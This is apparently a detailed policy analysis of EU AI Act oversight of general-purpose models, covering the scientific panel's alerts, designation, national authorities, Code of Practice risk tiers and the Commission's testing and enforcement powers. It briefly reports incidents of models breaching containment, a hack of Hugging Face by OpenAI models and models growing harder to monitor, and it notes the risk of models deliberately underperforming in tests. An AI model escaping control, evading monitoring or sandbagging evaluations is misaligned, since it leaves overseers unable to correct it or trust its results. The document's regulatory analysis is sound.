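| Start preparing an alert | No minimum | Nobody |
| Ask for a hearing | 3 | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for information from a provider | 20, including or acting through a rapporteur | The AI Office, which can refuse |
| Recommend a chair and vice-chair | 31 | The Commission, which appoints them |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat, which must agree |
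| Issue an alert | 31 | Nobody |

Preparing and issuing an alert are the only steps in this process that the panel can take on its own. The AI Office can close the alert but can't prevent the panel from sending it.

### Can an alert lead to designation?

Two provisions make it unclear how an alert leads to a designation. The first is Article 52(4), which lets the Commission designate a model following an alert under point (a) of Article 90(1), which covers concrete risks. One would expect it to cite point (b), which covers whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 still refers to point (a), so the Digital Omnibus did not change it.

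This may be a drafting mistake, but the reference can make sense. A model meets the second condition in Article 51 only once the Commission has decided that it is equivalent to the most advanced models. The Commission would already know about any such model, so the panel would have little reason to send an alert about it. An alert under point (b) would therefore normally concern the first condition, high-impact capabilities, and would typically be about a model above the compute threshold that the provider had failed to report. The Commission can designate such a model under Article 52(1), which doesn't mention alerts. Article 52(4) would then cover models that the panel considers dangerous for other reasons.

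This reading may assume that the Act was drafted more carefully than it was. Article 90(3) requires every alert to identify the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned", even though an alert under point (b) may be meant to establish whether the model has that status. Article 51 also refers to designation after a qualified alert without specifying which kind. Recital 113 describes alerts in general as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may qualify as models with systemic risk.

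In practice the reference probably matters little, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. It could treat an alert under point (b) as information and make its own case under Annex XIII. A provider might argue in court that the Commission had relied on the wrong kind of alert, but a well-reasoned decision would probably survive. The panel could also avoid the dispute by citing both points. That would be easy for the model that is good at cyberattacks, but harder for one that merely scores very well on general benchmarks, since a high score is not in itself a concrete risk.

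The second problem seems more serious. The panel regulation requires the AI Office to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93, and to close the alert if it launches none. It doesn't mention designation. Article 90 has a similar limit, because it refers to the powers in its own section of the Act, and Article 52, which covers designation, is in a different chapter.

If an alert were so thorough that the Commission needed no further information, the AI Office would have no reason to question the provider or evaluate the model. The implementing regulation would then require it to close the alert, even though the evidence supported designation. The Commission could still designate the model, because Article 52(4) gives it that power and an implementing regulation can't take it away. An alert can therefore lead to designation under Article 52, which is also how artificialintelligenceact.eu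 interprets the Act.

The panel should learn within two weeks of a complete alert whether the AI Office will investigate, but the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to designate the model. The panel might wait months for an answer on designation, or never get one. The Commission could fix this by adding designation to the regulation's list of possible responses, with a deadline for at least a preliminary view.

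### The panel's first six months

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the panel appears to have announced a qualified alert. The panel could have issued one without a public announcement. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but doesn't expressly require it to publish alerts.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of their models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers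 of the most advanced models around the world.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject in October, though it isn't clear whether the question came from the panel.

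These questions seem to be the panel's contribution to requests that the AI Office was making anyway, since the Commission doesn't describe them as a formal request backed by a third of the members. Contributing questions this way is quicker than the formal procedure, but the panel regulation doesn't guarantee members access to the answers. The AI Office can presumably share them with members who are working on a task for it.

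The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work. The panel had already helped with a major investigation, but its members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that Ó hÉigeartaigh briefed the member states on the panel's role five days before the meeting.

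The lack of an announced alert is weak evidence that the procedure doesn't work. By mid-October the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have pointed the AI Office to companies it was already questioning. Alerts should be more useful for models that nobody is watching, such as a distilled model below the threshold, or one that a second company has trained past 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider. The panel would be more of a disappointment if such a model caused serious harm and no member had warned about it.

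### Independence from the Commission

The rules protect the panel's independence from AI companies better than its independence from the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat, which manages members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The AI Office also decides whether the panel gets information from providers, and then judges the panel's alerts. The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November. The independence rules don't forbid holding both roles, because they concern ties to providers.

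These overlapping roles would matter most if the panel disagreed with the AI Office. For example, the Commission might accept a provider's rebuttal, and the panel might later suspect that the model does have high-impact capabilities. By raising an alert, the panel would imply that the Commission had made a mistake, and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would decide whether to pursue the alert. If the AI Office closed it, the panel would have no appeal under the regulation.

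The Commission's control has limits, though. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone. Under the panel regulation, the Commission can dismiss a member for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for an unwelcome vote. The Commission's call for candidates also says members can be dismissed if they can no longer contribute effectively. That ground is vaguer and could be abused, but it isn't in the regulation. The AI Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for information and how the Office decided them, so member states would notice if the Office kept refusing.

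The panel and the AI Office also have good reasons to work closely together. Sixty part-time experts need someone to organise meetings, handle confidential documents and obtain information from companies, and only the Commission can compel a provider to answer. The AI Office may often welcome an alert, because independent scientific support would help it justify action against a powerful company. A fully separate secretariat would make the panel more independent, but it would cost more and might know less about what the AI Office was investigating.

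Lack of time may prevent more alerts than interference from the Commission. The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a professor who spends three weeks documenting a risk the office has overlooked does so unpaid, on top of a university job. Yet the AI Office most needs alerts about the risks it has missed, and the Commission could pay for that work by changing one article of its own regulation.

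## What national authorities and the AI Board can do

National authorities inspect AI products in their own markets, so they may notice a dangerous model that the AI Office and the scientific panel have missed. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates in its preamble. A national authority therefore can't designate a model, block a designation or order a provider to evaluate its model for systemic risks.

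Governments have slightly more influence. They can block a change to the compute threshold through the Council, and a committee of member state representatives gives an opinion on implementing rules such as those for the scientific panel. A member state can also ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision without showing that the decision affects it directly. A government could therefore challenge the designation of a domestic company's model, or the Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal that the government thought was wrong.

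### Chatbots built on the same company's model

National authorities normally supervise AI systems, but many of the best-known chatbots run on their makers' own models. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office non-exclusive powers over such systems. The Digital Omnibus made those powers exclusive from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

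The Omnibus also extended the rule to cases where different companies in the same group develop the model and the system, so a developer can't return its chatbot to national supervision by moving it to a subsidiary.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even if the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in regulated products (such as medical devices), safety components of critical infrastructure, systems for use in the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

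The AI Office has also gained exclusive power over AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. For example, a shopping assistant on a very large marketplace now comes under the Office even if it runs on another company's model. ChatGPT comes under the Office both on this ground and because it runs on its provider's own model.

The Office has exclusive power over an organisation that uses a system (a deployer) only if that organisation is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a school uses ChatGPT to mark essays, the national authority still supervises the school.

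The AI Office must tell national authorities before it restricts or recalls an AI system in their market. When it requests information from a company, it must also send a copy of the request to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. It can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf or, if the authority agrees, borrow its experts. These rules apply when the Office supervises AI systems, but not when it supervises the models they are built on.

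### What a national authority can ask for

A national authority that is worried about a model can make four kinds of request.

| Request | When can the authority make it? | How quickly must the AI Office respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the scientific panel | When it needs expertise for its own market surveillance | It decides within two weeks of a complete request |
| Information about the model behind a system (Article 75(3)) | When it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it | It supplies what it considers relevant within 30 days |
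| Action on a system that the AI Office supervises (Article 75(2a)) | When it has good reason to suspect an infringement | It says within four months whether it will act |
| Use of the Commission's powers over a model (Article 88(2)) | When this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks | No deadline |

The AI Office can refuse a request for the panel's help if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. It also considers how much time the experts have and whether all member states get fair access to them. As with qualified alerts, the two weeks don't start until the Office has all the information it wants. If the Office agrees, the European Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The member state may have to pay them, at rates that the Omnibus ties to what the Commission would pay.

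The request for information is of little use for now because it covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so authorities have much less to investigate until then.

Article 88(2) comes closest to letting an authority request a designation, but it refers only to the powers in its own section of the Act, which don't include designation. The article on qualified alerts has the same limit. An authority can still send its evidence to the Commission and suggest a designation, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, but the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to reply.

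### A dangerous capability in a chatbot

Suppose a national authority tests a chatbot in January 2027 and finds that it can break into a simulated hospital network almost unaided. The chatbot runs on the efficient model from the earlier example, which is below the compute threshold.

If the same company made the chatbot and the model, the AI Office supervises both. The authority can ask the Office to act, but it must identify the provisions that the company has allegedly infringed. Being good at cyberattacks isn't in itself an infringement. An ordinary chatbot is not necessarily a high-risk system, and the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks doesn't apply to this model unless the Commission designates it. So the authority could have excellent evidence of a danger without having an infringement to report. It could look for a lesser breach, such as incomplete technical documentation,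 but that would only raise the cyber risk indirectly.

The authority must also send the request through its country's single contact point, which represents the national authorities to the EU and the public. If the country hasn't set one up, the request may stall. The new Article 75a might offer a way around this. It lets an authority ask the AI Office to assess a case when it merely "has reason to suspect" non-compliance, and doesn't mention the contact point. But it doesn't set a deadline either, and the Office could argue that Article 75a refers to the same procedure.

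Even if none of this goes wrong, the formal route is slow:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The authority finds the capability and asks for help from the scientific panel |
| 25 January | The AI Office approves the request for help |
| 8 March | The experts confirm the finding after six weeks of tests |
| 15 March | The contact point sends the request for action to the AI Office |
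| 15 July | Last day for the AI Office to say whether it will act |

The authority could skip the panel and get its answer by 11 May. Either way, the answer would cover only whether the AI Office will use its powers over the chatbot. Designating the model would be a separate decision with no deadline. If the Office investigated the chatbot, it could use what it learned in that decision, because the Omnibus allows it to use information from such an investigation for any purpose under the Act.

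If another company built the chatbot on this model, the national authority would supervise the chatbot and could act against it for breaking the rules for AI systems. But other products built on the same model would stay on the market. To address the model itself, the authority would have to use Article 88(2), which sets no deadline for an answer. This is odd, because an authority can count on a reply within four months when it asks about a system it doesn't supervise.

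The scientific panel may offer a better route in both cases. A national authority can't raise a qualified alert, but the experts who help it could urge the panel to raise one, as far as confidentiality allows. An alert doesn't have to allege an infringement, and the AI Office would have to respond much sooner. The difficulty would be getting a majority of the panel to vote for the alert.

In practice, an official who found something this alarming would probably phone the AI Office the same day, and the Office would be foolish to wait four months. The formal rules matter more when the evidence is disputed or the Office is busy with other cases, which is also when a small authority is most likely to give up.

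### What the AI Board adds

The AI Board lets member states share information and advise the Commission together. Under Article 66, it can advise on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, issue opinions on its own initiative and give the Commission its view on qualified alerts. Member states can also send the Board their opinions on alerts. In the example, the authority's government could ask the Board to discuss the chatbot, and other countries might report the same problem. Their reports would make the finding harder for the Commission to ignore, but it could still disagree.

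The Board meets too rarely to help much in an urgent case. It held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and, according to Uuk, expects to hold the next in early March. If the panel sent a complete alert in December, the AI Office would have to decide on it long before the March meeting. The Office must inform the Board before using its powers, but it can do that without a meeting. The Board could presumably agree an opinion in writing, though two weeks is a short time for 27 governments to do so.

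At the November meeting, member states shared their experience of topics including market surveillance and prohibited practices. The Board also endorsed new rules under which it will elect its own chair for two years. Ireland had chaired the meeting as holder of the Council's rotating presidency. A chair who serves for two years should be better able to follow a long investigation.

### How ready the member states are

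Member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact points. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament think tank briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That is a poor result for a task that mostly consists of naming an office. Some of the other 19 may have chosen a contact point without notifying the Commission, and more have probably notified it since.

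The Omnibus cites the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Most of Hungary's law implementing the Act took effect in December 2025, but some provisions on the market surveillance authority took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act LXXV of 2025 on the implementation of the European Union Regulation*.

A national authority may also lack the ability to test a frontier model. Some countries have relevant expertise elsewhere in government. France, for example, announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) in early 2025, which brings together existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency. The Act gives national AI safety institutes no formal role in designation, but they can get their findings to the Commission through a national authority, the AI Board or publication.

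Much of the testing that feeds into EU policy takes place at EU level. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. The AI Office is understaffed, and the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give it adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

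### Hungary's proposal for safety teams in laboratories

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would join companies' work while they developed and tested a model. It would assess the risks and could slow or stop development if it considered the model dangerous.

Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea again on 1 December as he arrived for a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that Europe would achieve more together than country by country (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He also pointed to a recent essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which supports bringing independent experts into development and testing.

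A team like this could detect a dangerous capability before release, which neither national inspections nor the compute threshold can do. But the power to stop development would go well beyond the Act and would probably need new legislation. Companies that train their models outside the EU would also have to let the team in.

Access might also achieve less than Hungary hopes. Martino Lena calls it necessary but only a first step, because the AI Office would still depend on companies' own ideas of what counts as safe. That seems right for a team that only observes, though it would depend on those ideas much less if it could run its own tests and halt a project.

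Although the proposal comes from a national government, it would not give national authorities any more power.

### One decision or a second opinion

The case for letting only the Commission designate models is strong. A model is the same in every member state, so it would make little sense for Portugal to treat it as a systemic risk while Finland did not. If each country could designate models, a provider might face 27 sets of questions, or settle in the most lenient country. The EU's data protection law gives the leading role to the authority where a company has its main EU establishment, and critics have long blamed this for slow and uneven enforcement. People who can evaluate frontier models are also scarce, and spreading them across 27 countries would leave most authorities with too few.

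The drawback is that the Commission could miss a dangerous model or misjudge one, and no other public authority in the EU could designate it instead. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post, according to 高. National authorities might not have found out any sooner, but a hospital regulator or a national cybersecurity agency may well be the first to see how attackers use a model. They also know which local systems are vulnerable, which the AI Office can't easily learn from Brussels.

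The Commission could get a second opinion on designations and still make the decision itself, as it does with medicines, where national agencies assess the evidence first. For AI models, a modest first step would be to let national authorities formally propose a designation, without having to allege an infringement, and to require the Commission to give a reasoned answer within a fixed time. The Omnibus already requires an answer within four months for chatbots built on the same company's model, so it would be easy to do the same for the models themselves.

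## Judging dangerous capabilities after classification: risk tiers and model reports

Classification places a model in the systemic-risk category, usually because of its training compute, but it doesn't establish whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

The provider is the first to judge whether a model's capabilities are too dangerous. Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model but doesn't specify which ones are. The AI Office can run its own evaluations later. Most of the detail on how providers should make this judgment is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A provider that signs the code commits to a procedure for deciding whether its model is safe enough to release.

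### The four risks every signatory must assess

The chapter lists four risks that a signatory has to assess for every systemic-risk model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
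- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond the four, such as major accidents or the concentration of power. They can drop only these additional risks, and only if the risks turn out not to stem from the model.

### Tiers, tests and the decision to proceed

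For each of the four risks, the provider defines systemic risk tiers in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. They can also account for what a model tends to do, which matters most for loss of control.

Reaching a tier doesn't in itself rule out a release. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier would require and explain how the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a set of hacking tasks and a model scores 50%. If better tools usually add 15 points within a few months of release, the provider should treat the model as if it had already reached the tier.

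If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider promises not to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may have to withdraw a model already on the market. This is the strictest promise in the chapter, although the provider defines which risks are unacceptable.

Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

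Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. To meet that second exception, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The provider chooses the evaluators, and no particular institute has a right to take part. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

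### What the AI Office receives, and when

The provider sends the AI Office its framework, which covers all its models, and a model report on each new one. The table continues the earlier example of a company that notifies the Commission on 21 September 2026. We assume that the company releases its model on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 19 October 2026 | Confirm its framework, at most four weeks after notifying |
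| 26 October 2026 | Give the AI Office the full framework, within five business days |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the model report, by the time of release |
| 22 March 2027 | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a short interim one at release |
| 1 September 2027 | Update the report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and has changed |

The model report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains all relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let a reader see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a broken test.

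The AI Office therefore receives the reasoning behind a release in some detail, but possibly not before release day. The chapter includes no waiting period in which the Office could read the report and object. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Cyber risk at Google, from tier to release

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how one provider that has signed the Code makes the decision. Its main tiers are "Critical Capability Levels". Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

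As part of its analysis of cyberattack risk, Google DeepMind studied several high-impact attacks, estimated the cost of each step with experts, and asked how far AI could reduce it, according to its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. A model can be very good at one part of an attack without making the whole attack much cheaper. If an attack costs €1 million, and €600,000 of that goes on finding and exploiting software flaws, a model that makes this step 90% cheaper would lower the total by 54%. The same reduction in a €50,000 step would lower the total by only 4.5%.

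Google then sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company tests models with the tools and extra computing power that users are likely to have, and compares the results with the threshold.

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a service that tracks companies' policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Google may have tested the model under an earlier version of the framework. Under framework version 3.1, Google would follow this result with a closer analysis with internal and external experts, and then a response plan. The plan would normally involve safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google can move the alert threshold instead.

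The decision to release follows almost automatically from the capability assessment. Under version 3.1, the risk is acceptable if a model has reached none of the capability levels. In April 2026 Google added a lower set of levels for some risks, including chemical and biological ones, but not for cyber. A model between the alert threshold and the critical level for cyber is therefore acceptable for release, so the decision depends on Google's judgement that the model hasn't reached the critical level. Google concedes that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

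If the model had reached the critical level, Google could still have released it after reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It would have needed a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and adequate protection against theft of the model. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google applies the condition about remaining risk only to external releases, while the Code's commitment also covers development and the provider's own use. Google could reply that its own staff are unlikely to attack anyone, and that its separate category for models that misbehave on their own does cover high-risk internal use.

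When Google judges the remaining risk, it can also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already available, another such model adds little danger. This is sensible for a single release, but if every provider reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The AI Office seems to share this worry. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a note from the civil society project CADE, covers a meeting on 17 July 2026 about clauses that let a provider respond to competitors' potentially unsafe models by advancing its own. The Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

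### Forecasts of the next tier

For every risk with tiers, the provider must also include in its framework a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions. The signatories discussed these forecasts in March 2026.

Forecasts matter because the rest of the procedure may come too late for anyone who has to prepare. Suppose a provider forecasts in October 2026 that it has a 20% chance of passing its next cyber tier by the end of June 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of December. If hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable software, they would have to act on the 20% chance and start immediately to be ready by July. If they wait for the model report, they will be exposed for the nine months it takes to replace the software.

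Forecasts from several providers would be even more useful. If three providers each had an independent 30% chance of passing the same level within a year, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. But they use similar chips and methods, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the true figure is probably between 30% and 66%. The calculation works only if all three define the level the same way.

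The hospitals might not see any of this. The AI Office receives the full framework but has to respect its confidentiality, and a company would probably want to remove the date of its next big advance from the published summary. A provider might also prefer to forecast a late date, since an early one invites questions. The AI Office could discourage this by keeping a record of each provider's forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

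Someone at the Office would have to do that work. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting complained that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they called for a foresight unit. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

### Can anyone compare the tiers?

The main criticism of the chapter is that each provider defines its own tiers, so a model rated below the critical level at one company may be more dangerous than a model rated above it at another. Scoring choices also make results harder to compare. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted a refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

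Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If a tier begins at 60%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts them that way, which is the cautious choice, and disclosed that it does. Another provider could count them as failures and publish a score that makes its model look much safer.

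CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even self-defined tiers have an advantage, because a provider that has to set them in advance can't quietly become more tolerant of risk when a release is due. They still constrain providers only loosely, because providers can revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025 and added the lower levels seven months later. Adding levels looks like a tightening, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a "sharper" definition is a higher bar. Signatories must at least keep a changelog that explains each update, and the AI Office sees it.

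The usual reply to the criticism is that fixed tiers would soon be outdated. Martino Lena herself thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for technology that changes so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers have to make judgement calls. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies were outliers without telling any of them what to decide.

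The reply is convincing about tests, because models master benchmarks quickly and a law that named one would probably need changing within a year or two. It is much weaker about risk levels. A level such as "lets one amateur carry out an attack that used to take a professional team" remains usable after a benchmark becomes outdated, because testers can check the same ability with new tasks.

The chapter already contains a description of this kind, in its account of the outside attackers a provider should protect its models from. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. The drafters could probably define a common cyber tier in similarly precise terms, for instance by whether a model lets one person do what that group could do.

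Even so, providers appear to be converging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its members, all leading AI developers, on the core thresholds for cyber risk. The risk categories already match fairly well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the Code's four risks under slightly different names. A free template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, follows the Code closely and has a section for the forecasts, so smaller providers can at least use the same headings.

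But levels with similar headings aren't necessarily equivalent, and companies seeking a consensus may settle on whatever the least cautious of them can accept. A few common levels, with tests that the AI Office updates, would address most of the criticism, and providers could still keep their own tiers. The Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

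### Who signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The list was longer on 1 August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. Signatories can leave at any time.

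The length of the list is a poor guide to the safety chapter, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced that it would not sign at all, and it isn't on the list. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

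A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. According to the European Commission, it should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the provider works. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

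Some non-signatories already have published safety policies to start from. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA among twelve companies with such policies. Forecasts are harder to replace. Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers or predictions about them, so a provider outside the Code could plausibly meet its duties without estimating when its models will become more dangerous. The AI Office would have to ask for such an estimate, and the provider might never have made one.

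## Checking a provider's account and restricting a model

Most of what the AI Office knows about a new model comes from its provider. Until 2 August 2026, the Office could ask a provider to explain its notification or model report but couldn't force it to answer. The Commission now has four powers, listed roughly in order of severity.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
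| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating the risks of a systemic-risk model |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; to require safeguards, it also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
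| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

### From a question to a fine

Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the others, because the Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the company trained it. The Commission can fine a provider for not answering or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a company takes a bigger risk by exaggerating its safeguards in reply to a request than in a blog post.

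Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. If the model is designated as having systemic risk, the Office can also investigate those risks without requesting information first.

That last restriction complicates designation. The Commission would want to test the efficient model from the earlier example, which is very good at cyberattacks, thoroughly before designating it. But it can investigate the model's systemic risks under Article 92 only once the model has systemic-risk status. A compliance check might not help, because the provider may well be meeting the few duties that apply to an ordinary model.

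The Commission could still test the public version, as any customer can. It could also wait for the panel to raise a qualified alert about a concrete risk, which the panel can do for any general-purpose model. Article 92 mentions such alerts as an occasion for an evaluation, but the provider could reply that, even after an alert, the article refers only to models with systemic risk.

Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint a representative. The power doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. So if a provider skipped its safety evaluations, the Commission couldn't use this power to make it carry them out. It could fine the provider, or evaluate the model itself and then require safeguards. The omission may be a drafting error, but it makes the strictest duties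 slower to enforce than the duty to have a copyright policy.

A provider can be fined for ignoring what Article 93 calls a "request". Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider may offer to add safeguards. If the European Commission accepts the offer, it can make the promise binding and close the matter. The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to reopen proceedings over a fine if the provider breaks the promise.

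The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, but a recall could cost more. If a quarter of that company's revenue came from the EU and depended on the recalled model, a six-month recall would cost it €2.5 billion in revenue. For a large provider, the threat of restriction is probably stronger than the threat of a fine, especially since the EU may struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

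artificialintelligenceact.eu finds it highly plausible that the Commission can also fine providers for breaking procedural rules, such as the duty to notify it of a model above the compute threshold. Article 101 refers only to "the relevant provisions" of the Act, so a provider could dispute this in court.

### What the Commission's testers can see

A company can make an evaluation nearly worthless without refusing it, for example by giving testers a slow connection, a version with every filter switched on, or too few queries to find the model's limits. The implementing regulation deals with this in some detail.

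When the Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means and the deadline, and it can set minimum speeds. It can ask for the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Testers can inspect and change the state of the system while they use the model. The access can include everything available to the provider's own employees, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

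The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. A company that could read the Commission's questions might train its model to do well on them, or work out which risk the Commission was worried about. Without these logs, though, the provider can't easily show that a surprising result came from a mistake by the testers.

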